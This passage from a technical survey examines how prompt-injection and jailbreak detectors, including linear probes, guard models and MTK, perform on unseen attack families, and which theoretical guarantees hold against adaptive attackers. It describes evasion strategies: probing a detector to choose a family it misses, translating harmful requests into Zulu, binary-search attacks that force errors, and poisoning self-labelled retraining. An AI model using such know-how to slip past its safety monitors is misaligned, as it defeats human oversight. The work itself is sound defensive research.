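The first row is a version of the earlier idea of making the network represent old and new data similarly. Its small average gain was unstable. In repeated runs, accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings may exist.

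### Leaving out a whole category

Leaving out one dataset may still leave similar attacks in training. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories of datasets.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
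| Benign (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only harmful requests became much harder to classify. Prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so training a probe on one helped it classify the other.

The experiment that found a one-point drop for jailbreaks did not remove every jailbreak from training. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin counted both as mixed datasets, outside the four categories. The result shows that training on WildJailbreak helped the probe little with Yanismiraoui, and vice versa, but not how well the probe would recognise jailbreaks if it had never seen one.

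Training on other indirect injection datasets sometimes lowered accuracy on the one held out. Accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when BIPIA and InjecAgent were left out of training along with it.

### Does a simpler detector transfer better?

Structural risk minimisation favours a simpler classifier when data are scarce, and Li and colleagues argue that new domains call for an even simpler one. Fomin compared three detectors of very different capacity on Llama-3.1-8B.

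| Detector | VC dimension | LODO accuracy | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 81.8% | 0.912 |
| Linear probe, 131,072 sparse features | 131,073 | 74.5% | 0.838 |
| Two-layer network, 2.1 million weights | about 2 million or more | 80.1% | 0.841 |

The simplest detector had the best averages, as the theory would suggest. But the two-layer network was more accurate than the simple probe on 11 of the 17 datasets, tied on two and was less accurate on four. Its average accuracy was lower largely because of LLMail, where it caught 46% of attacks and the simple probe caught 71%.

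The ranking also depends on the language model. On Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe on sparse features was more accurate than the linear probe on activations (76.2% against 68.3%). On Llama-3.1-8B, the sparse features came from an earlier layer than the activations, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity either.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers did much worse than larger ones, which were fine-tuned language models. The simple classifiers used counts of words or short strings of characters, with more weight on rarer ones. In one test, the researchers mixed nine sources of prompts and split them at random. In another, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The false-alarm figures below follow from the accuracy and precision they report.

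| Classifier | TPR, familiar sources | TPR, left-out sources | Benign prompts flagged, of 100 from a left-out source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | 0 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 95.9% | 26.0% | about 3 |
| Linear classifier on words | 95.5% | 27.0% | 7 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 47.9% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 66.5% | about 21 |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | 95.6% | 97.5% | about 41 |

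On familiar sources, the classifiers perform almost the same. On left-out sources, their TPRs range from 6% to 97.5%. Some of this spread comes from differences in their thresholds, since the classifiers that caught more attacks also flagged more benign prompts. But Gemma's TPR was about 40 points higher than the linear word classifier's, with about 14 more false alarms per 100 prompts, so it was probably also better at distinguishing attacks from benign prompts.

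The F1 score combines the TPR with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. It barely reflects false alarms in this test because the left-out sources contain 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.985, slightly above Mamba's 0.981.

Another reason to doubt Mamba's result is that its training data may have included prompts from the supposedly left-out sources. Majhi and colleagues used one trained copy of Mamba in all their tests, including the test with all nine sources mixed together. Training on the left-out sources made a large difference for Gemma, whose F1 score on the same five sources was 0.795 when it trained on the other four and 0.997 when its training data included all nine.

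The classifiers based on word counts failed because they had learned little about words that were rare or absent in the training sources, and their scores did not reveal the failures. One pipeline sent a prompt to Mamba if LightGBM's score was within 0.15 of the midpoint. LightGBM and a simple keyword filter missed 2,307 of the left-out attacks, and Mamba recovered 397 of these. Most of the rest never reached Mamba because LightGBM had confidently scored them as benign.

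These comparisons do not show that higher capacity itself helps. DeBERTa and Gemma had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before fine-tuning, so they had some information about words missing from the four training sources. VC dimension does not measure this advantage. Neither study varied the strength of weight decay on a fixed set of features, which would test Li and colleagues' advice more directly.

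Downloadable guard models are similarly uneven. Fomin found that Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the harmful requests. Deepset's detector caught nearly everything but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. The models may have been trained on the public datasets used in the evaluation, so these are not clean tests on unseen attacks. The first two results also partly reflect different definitions of an attack, since Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content and ProtectAI's detector to detect attempts to override instructions.

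### Twelve families and four detectors

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on attack families instead of datasets. They used MTK, described earlier, and three other detectors that examine a model's internal workings. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which indicate how the model's weights would change in training, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. The fourth detector was a linear probe trained on 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly worded harmful ones, so all twelve attack families were new to it.

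The table shows results on Llama-3, with thresholds set on prompts from real users. SAA is the family of suffix attacks that MTK almost entirely missed.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, 12 families | Mean TPR, 5% FPR target | Mean TPR, 1% FPR target | SAA: AUROC | SAA: TPR, 5% FPR target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
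| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.090 | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0.0% |

The table is not a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this model. But the weakness extends across detectors and models. At a target FPR of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any of the four models. At a target of 5%, 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. Nine such pairs remained when SAA was excluded, and harmful requests translated into Zulu accounted for eight of them.

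All four detectors missed SAA on Llama-3, but they differed in how they ranked the attacks against benign prompts. MTK ranked the attacks above most benign prompts, but its threshold was slightly too high to catch them. The linear probe ranked them only a little better than chance. HiddenDetect ranked an SAA attack below a benign prompt 91% of the time, so lowering its threshold would mostly have added false alarms.

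A much cruder method, based on perplexity, caught every SAA attack on Llama-3. Perplexity measures roughly how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and the strange suffixes in SAA are very hard to predict. The method's mean TPR over the twelve families was only 23.3%, because most of the other families read like ordinary language.

A linear probe trained on 1,600 prompts separated benign prompts from plain harmful requests very well in cross-validation, but it caught no SAA attacks. Vapnik's bound is vacuous for a probe trained on so few prompts, and even a tight bound would not have predicted this failure, because it would apply only to the error on benign prompts and plain harmful requests.

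### False alarms on new benign traffic

Benign prompts can also come from a new distribution. In Fomin's test, the probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged about 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. Because the sample is small, the false positive rate (FPR) on new prompts from the same source may differ from 5%, but in theory it would exceed about 9% less than 5% of the time. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the linear probe's FPR ranged from 12.4% to 19.8% across the four language models. Most combinations of detector and model exceeded 9%, even after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

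The cause was the kind of prompt, not the small sample. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR on that dataset was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Dolly prompts were also part of the data used to build MTK and the linear probe, so both gave them unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for real users.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The linear probe's mean TPR fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The earlier figures were higher because the detectors were raising more false alarms than the developer intended to accept.

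Fomin's probe also catches far fewer jailbreaks when false alarms are strictly limited. Under LODO, it caught 71.2% of jailbreaks while flagging 6.8% of benign prompts. With a threshold that flagged 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across left-out datasets, so a developer could not have chosen it from the training data.

False alarms are easier to predict than missed attacks. A company can sample its own benign traffic before a new attack appears, and a held-out sample of that traffic gives a valid upper bound on the false positive rate as long as user behaviour stays much the same.

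### Adding examples of one family

The obvious response to a known attack is to add examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples stored in MTK with prompts resembling SAA, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They reset the threshold each time to keep the FPR near 5%.

| Language model | SAA: TPR, control | SAA: TPR, SAA examples | Other 11 families: TPR, control | Other 11 families: TPR, SAA examples |
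|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-2, the new examples greatly improved detection of SAA with no apparent drawback. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, they fixed SAA detection but reduced the TPR on other families by six or seven points. On Mistral, they did not improve SAA detection and severely reduced performance on everything else.

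A high joint error $\lambda$ between old and new attacks would produce a trade-off like this, but the experiment does not show that $\lambda$ is high. MTK learns what benign prompts look like in relation to its stored examples and flags prompts that differ, rather than searching for the detector with the fewest errors. Adding attacks can change what counts as normal in unhelpful ways, so a developer who adds a new family should retest the detector on all the old ones.

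### Two detectors that did well on unseen attacks

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, found almost no drop in performance when they left whole attack families out of training. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. They trained it on three families of these attacks and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The mean true positive rate (TPR) was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

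AdvGuard has an easier task than a detector that must judge a single prompt. It links each query in a session to the most similar earlier query, if the two are similar enough. Once a linked group reaches about 30 queries and looks unusually large, a neural network classifies it using the strength and pattern of the links, not the wording of the queries.

Attacks in all four families try many variations of a similar request, so they produce similar patterns of links even though their wording differs. In terms of the 2010 theorem, the divergence between old and new families is probably small in this representation, and one classifier can handle them all. An attack that succeeds with a single query would leave no such pattern. The part of AdvGuard that reads prompts one at a time caught only 69% of attacks. When Nayan and colleagues tested the full system on jailbreaks, it caught 93.7%, with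 an FPR of 10.1%.

Four families are also a small sample. Even if one fixed detector had passed on four families drawn at random, that result would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on at most 53% of other families.

The other favourable result concerns models that accept images as well as text. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LoD, a detector trained without any jailbreaks. A linear classifier at each layer of the model is trained on only 100 pairs to separate safe inputs from plainly harmful ones. Each classifier estimates how likely an input is to be harmful, which gives a list of numbers, one per layer. A second network, trained only on safe inputs, learns to compress and reconstruct these lists. LoD flags an input if this network reconstructs its list badly.

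Across six kinds of attack, LoD's mean AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models. The attacks lowered the layers' estimates of harm, but not to the level of safe inputs. Training on plain harmful requests therefore helped LoD detect disguised ones, as it helped the *AttentionSwitch* defence described earlier.

LoD also offers some evidence on capacity. When Liang and colleagues gave the second network all the raw activations instead of one number per layer, performance fell more than in any of their other variations. Reducing the input to a few dozen numbers helped because those numbers were relevant to harm, which limiting the number of features would not by itself have ensured.

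LoD may have benefited from differences between datasets that have nothing to do with attacks, because the safe inputs came from one dataset and nearly all the harmful requests came from others. The researchers also set LoD's practical threshold using about 100 safe inputs from the same dataset as the safe test inputs, so the test avoided the change in benign traffic that caused so many false alarms for MTK and the linear probe.

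Training on plain harmful requests was not enough for the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues to detect SAA on three of four models. LoD's lowest AUROC on every model was for an attack called MML, falling to 0.88 on the model CogVLM, where GradSafe scored 1.00 on the same attack. On the model LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.99 for MML but 0.03 for an attack called UMK, which means that it ranked nearly every UMK attack as safer than the safe inputs.

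## What can be guaranteed when attackers adapt and attacks keep changing?

An attacker who can test a detector before choosing an attack family will choose one that the detector misses, so a low average error over random families offers little protection. Some guarantees in learning theory hold against such an attacker, but they require limits on what the attacker can do, correct labels supplied after the detector has made its predictions, or a detector that may decline to classify some prompts.

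### Choosing a family after probing the detector

Under the random-families model, a detector that fails on 5% of families has a 5% chance of failing on the next one. This holds only if the next family is drawn without regard to the detector. Suppose instead that an attacker draws families from the same meta-distribution, tries each one on the detector and keeps the first that works. The chance of finding one within $k$ draws is

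$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 23% for 5 draws and 95% for 59. A developer also needs 59 passed tests to limit the failing share to 5%, so the attacker can get around the guarantee with about as much work as it took to establish it.

The attacker then sends prompts from that family alone. On Llama-3, an attacker who had tried all twelve families on MTK would pick SAA, which MTK almost entirely missed. The meta-distribution has not changed, but the family that arrives is not a random draw because the attacker's choice depends on the detector. A developer can reduce $k$ by limiting how often each user can probe the detector, but a skilled attacker who adjusts prompts in response to the results will usually need fewer attempts than one who draws families at random.

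Adaptive testing has broken many published defences, including all ten methods for detecting adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017.

### Detectors that may abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker needs only one misclassified example, because they can send it repeatedly. A classifier that must label every input then has 100% error on that attacker's inputs, however rare its mistakes are elsewhere. The paper therefore allows the classifier to reject some inputs, giving them no label. A jailbreak detector could pass rejected prompts to a person or a slower judge.

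In their model, the developer first trains a detector $f$ on $n$ labelled prompts from $D$. A batch of $n$ ordinary prompts then arrives, and an attacker who knows $f$, the training data and the algorithm can replace any number of them. The developer then examines the whole unlabelled batch and decides which prompts to reject.

Rejectron, the algorithm for this last step, searches the class for a second detector that agrees with $f$ on every training prompt but disagrees with it on many of the incoming ones. It rejects the prompts on which the two disagree, then repeats the search among the rest. It stops when no detector in the class disagrees with $f$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch.

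Suppose the class contains a detector $f^*$ that is always right, and $f$ made no training errors. The two then agree on the training prompts. When Rejectron stops, $f$'s remaining errors make up at most $\varepsilon$ of the batch, because otherwise $f^*$ would qualify as a second detector and Rejectron would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects a training prompt, and a counting argument based on the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that it will therefore accept most new prompts from $D$.

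With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the batch that $f$ accepts and misclassifies is at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2h\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $h$ is the VC dimension. The same limit applies to the share of the original, unmodified prompts that it would reject. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for a guarantee against any new attack family, provided that the detector may abstain and the developer has a large unlabelled batch.

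The limit is 5.4% for a threshold on a fixed score ($h=1$) with 10,000 training prompts and 10,000 incoming ones. It is above 100% for the linear probe on 104,634 prompts, and reducing it to 10% would take about 21 million prompts of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes both samples must grow in proportion to $h/\varepsilon^2$, so a better algorithm could not remove this requirement in general.

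In the Zulu example, $f_0$ labels all Zulu prompts benign and $f_1$ labels them all attacks. If the developer has trained $f_0$ and Zulu prompts make up more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, Rejectron finds $f_1$ and rejects every Zulu prompt. This blocks the translated attacks, but also every ordinary question in Zulu. If Zulu prompts make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, Rejectron may accept them all. With a limit of 5.4%, an attacker whose prompts are 5% of the traffic could get all of them through without violating the guarantee.

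The limit on rejections also applies only to the old distribution. If ordinary traffic shifts from $D$ to $D'$, then

$$\text{rejection rate on }D'\le\text{rejection rate on }D+\text{TV}(D,D'),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If a detector rejects 5% of old benign traffic and a fifth of that traffic is replaced by something new, it may reject up to 25%. The theorem protects the developer against missed attacks partly by allowing unlimited rejections of unfamiliar prompts, whoever sent them.

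The guarantee becomes weaker if no detector in the class is perfect. Suppose the best one has an error of $\eta$ on both old and new prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can then guarantee that errors and rejections are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta=2\%$.

They also tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one test, the attacker found one misread example of each letter and added 3,000 barely altered copies to the batch. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain but does not examine the batch first, accepted and misread most of the copies. A simple classifier trained to tell the old letters from the new batch could reject the copies while rejecting few ordinary letters.

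### Testing a batch before trusting the detector

Klivans and colleagues proposed tests in 2023 that accept or reject a whole batch of new data at once. One test compares the moments of the old and new data, which are the averages of features and of products of features. If the moments match closely enough, the error on the new data is provably low for several kinds of classifier. With 4,096 activations as features, the test would have to compare about 8.4 million moments even if it used only single activations and products of two. The guarantees also assume that the old data follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, and a language model's activations may not.

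Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole batches is computationally no easier than rejecting individual prompts. A batch test that rejects has distinguished the new sample from the old one. Their method uses this to build a weak test for single prompts, then strengthens that test by dividing the possible prompts into regions. It rejects prompts in regions that contain far more new prompts than old ones, and classifies prompts in regions where the batch test accepts.

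Without assumptions about the training data, an efficient batch test for linear classifiers, including linear probes, would be hard to find, because it would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, a long-standing open problem. This difficulty disappears if the learner can choose points and ask for their labels before seeing the new batch. For a probe, those points would be activation vectors, and a person could label one only if the developer found a prompt that produced it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fits a polynomial to the labelled data, then uses unlabelled old and new data to decide which inputs to reject.

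*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite VC dimension also gives a guarantee for batch tests. A defence then exists that nearly always accepts ordinary batches and either rejects an attacker's batch or makes few errors on it, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. For some more complex tasks, the paper uses cryptography to construct attacks that fool every efficient defender and that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary data. Nobody has shown that jailbreak detection is such a task, but the construction rules out a general guarantee that a good enough test will notice every harmful shift.

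### Mistakes over a whole sequence

Online learning makes no assumption about where prompts come from. A detector labels one prompt at a time, sees the correct label and updates. The theory bounds the number of mistakes over the whole sequence, assuming that some classifier in the class labels every prompt correctly.

A detector can give each prompt the label favoured by most of the classifiers in the class that have been right so far. Each mistake the detector makes then eliminates at least half of those classifiers, so it makes at most $\log_2 M$ mistakes if the class contains $M$ classifiers. A linear probe with 4,097 numbers stored at 16 bits each belongs to a class of at most $2^{65{,}552}$ probes, so this strategy makes at most 65,552 mistakes, whatever the attacker does. That bound is large, and the strategy is far too slow to run.

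With real-valued weights, $M$ is infinite, and the *Littlestone dimension* replaces $\log_2 M$. It is defined using trees of prompts in which all paths from top to bottom have the same length and the correct label of each prompt determines which prompt comes next. A class shatters a tree if, for every path, some classifier in the class produces all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of prompts per path in any tree the class can shatter. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, because any shattered set of prompts can be arranged as a shattered tree in which every path contains the same prompts.

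The Littlestone dimension is exactly the number of mistakes an attacker can force. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia show how the attacker forces that many. It starts at the top of a shattered tree, waits for each prediction, declares it wrong and follows the branch for the opposite label. Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that some learner never makes more mistakes than this.

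A threshold on a line shows how different the two dimensions can be. Suppose prompts have scores between 0 and 1, and every prompt at or above an unknown threshold is an attack. This class has VC dimension 1. The attacker begins with a score of 0.5:

- If the detector says "benign", the correct label is "attack". The threshold is then at most 0.5, and the next score is 0.25.
- If the detector says "attack", the correct label is "benign". The threshold is then above 0.5, and the next score is 0.75.

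In each round, the detector makes a mistake and the range of possible thresholds halves. After 20 mistakes the range is about a millionth of its original width, but it still contains infinitely many thresholds, so the attacker can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a collection of machine-checked results, uses the same binary search. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, note that neural networks have infinite Littlestone dimension too.

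If scores were random, the detector would rarely see one in such a narrow range. VC theory relies on that rarity, but an attacker who chooses each score can pick scores inside the range.

### Limits on the attacker

The binary search requires the attacker to choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies an attacker who must fix all $n$ prompts in advance and show them, without labels, to the learner. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. For example, thresholds can label a million known scores in only 1,000,001 ways, so the majority strategy makes at most 19 mistakes. For a linear probe with $h=4{,}097$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a limit of about 38,000 mistakes on a million prompts. To use these limits, a developer would need to have all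 the future prompts in advance.

Another way to limit the attacker is to require some randomness in each choice. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let the attacker choose a new distribution for each prompt after seeing everything so far, provided that no prompt is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. In the threshold example with $\sigma=0.01$, the attacker could concentrate on a hundredth of the line but could not choose an exact score. Once the detector had narrowed the threshold to a range of width 0.0001, the next score would fall inside that range at most 1% of the time.

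Over $T$ prompts, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed classifier is then roughly $\sqrt{Th\ln(T/(h\sigma))}$ when $T$ is large. The VC dimension $h$ replaces the Littlestone dimension, even though the attacker is adaptive. This assumption suits measurements with some natural noise better than jailbreaks, because attackers control every character of a jailbreak.

### Attacks mixed with ordinary traffic

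A third model is closer to a deployed detector's situation. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) assume that ordinary prompts are i.i.d. but that an attacker can insert any number of others. The detector may abstain, and abstaining incurs a penalty only on ordinary prompts.

A detector that can abstain defeats the binary search without making a mistake. It flags scores at or above the lowest known attack, passes scores at or below the highest known benign prompt, and abstains in the gap between them. The $i$-th ordinary prompt falls in the gap with probability at most $2/i$, because among the first $i$ ordinary prompts only the highest-scoring benign prompt and the lowest-scoring attack could fall there. Over 10,000 ordinary prompts, this adds up to fewer than 20 abstentions on average. Once their labels are known, inserted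 prompts can only narrow the gap.

Other classes are harder to learn. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a learner that does not know the distribution of ordinary prompts. They prove that for one class of VC dimension 1, an attacker can force this learner to average at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions over a million prompts.

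Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settled how good such guarantees can be. Their method considers the classifiers that are still consistent with past labels and measures how much uncertainty would remain after each possible label. It abstains if a lot would remain either way, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves more. A mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary prompts, then for any $\beta>0$

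$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{h\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad\text{expected wrongful abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

This holds even against adaptive attackers. For a threshold and a million prompts, setting $\beta=T$ gives at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two wrongful abstentions. For a linear probe with $h=4{,}097$, setting $\beta=100$ gives at most about 66,000 mistakes and 20,000 wrongful abstentions.

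A developer will not know the exact distribution of ordinary activations. Even so, a detector can keep both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to the order of $\sqrt{hT}$ if the attacker fixes the inserted prompts in advance. Blanchard and colleagues also cover adaptive attackers for linear classifiers, but their bound for $p$ features includes a term of order $p^5$, which is about $10^{18}$ when $p$ is 4,096.

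All these results assume one classifier in the class is always right. Most also assume the learner eventually sees the correct label of every prompt, but a company handling millions of prompts cannot have people label them all. Blanchard and colleagues have versions in which the learner sees only the labels of prompts it classified.

### Retraining every week

*JailbreaksOverTime* tests a practical form of online learning in which the detector supplies its own labels. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from logs of real chatbot use. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 by sampling from 76 templates on the website JailbreakChat, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes at the time. Because many jailbreaks share a template,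 the dataset contains far fewer independent attacks than jailbreak prompts.

The main detector is a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters. People labelled the first month of data. After that, the detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set and retrained the detector for the following week.

They also built a separate monitor for new kinds of attack. It finds prompts that drew a harmful response, separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and replaces it with ten others. If a small language model's answers to these cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak. It therefore detects jailbreaks by their effect and needs no training examples.

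| Method | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made detector | 13.1% |
| Detector trained on the first month only | 2.0% |
| Detector retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |
| Detector retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% |
| Monitor, jailbreaks that drew a harmful response | 4.1% |
| Monitor, all jailbreak attempts | 18.5% |

Self-labelling worked as well as human labelling because the attacks changed slowly. From one week to the next, a fixed detector's error can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two weeks' distributions of labelled prompts. If only 1% of traffic is new each week, a detector that was accurate last week will still label most of this week's prompts correctly, and it can be retrained on those labels before the next change.

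The retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. The monitor caught 59% and 40%. The 0.2% miss rate therefore applies to gradual change in human-written jailbreaks, and is almost no help in predicting performance against a sudden new technique.

Developers can retrain a detector on new attack families instead of forecasting how it will perform on them, but the detector then learns each family only after a delay. Suppose attackers send 1,000 prompts a week from a new family, the detector initially catches 12%, and the developer takes nine days to find, label and train on examples. About 1,100 attacks get through in that time. The developer can shorten the delay without knowing anything about the next family, but this approach provides no bound on the damage done before the update.

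Updating a detector on its own labels can reinforce its errors. At a 12% detection rate, it would label about 1,056 of 1,200 GCG prompts benign, and retraining on them would teach it to keep missing the attack. False alarms would enter the training set as attacks and teach it to keep flagging benign prompts.

The researchers saw signs of this when the first detector was weaker, with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a 1% FPR, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 97.5% when retrained on its own labels, and 99.8% when retrained on human labels. When it was retrained on its own labels every two months, it caught 96.3%. When the researchers trained only a classification head on a frozen model, which is similar to a probe, self-labelling reduced detection from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. They ran each comparison only once, so the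 smallest differences may be noise, but human labels were clearly better every time.

The monitor can supply some of the missing labels. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 57% drew a harmful response, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those. Analysts could check what it flags and add confirmed attacks to the training set.

The study assumes that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design prompts to evade it. An attacker who does both can choose a technique very unlike those in last week's traffic, and may also try to exploit the self-labelling by sending prompts that the detector will mislabel and then learn from.
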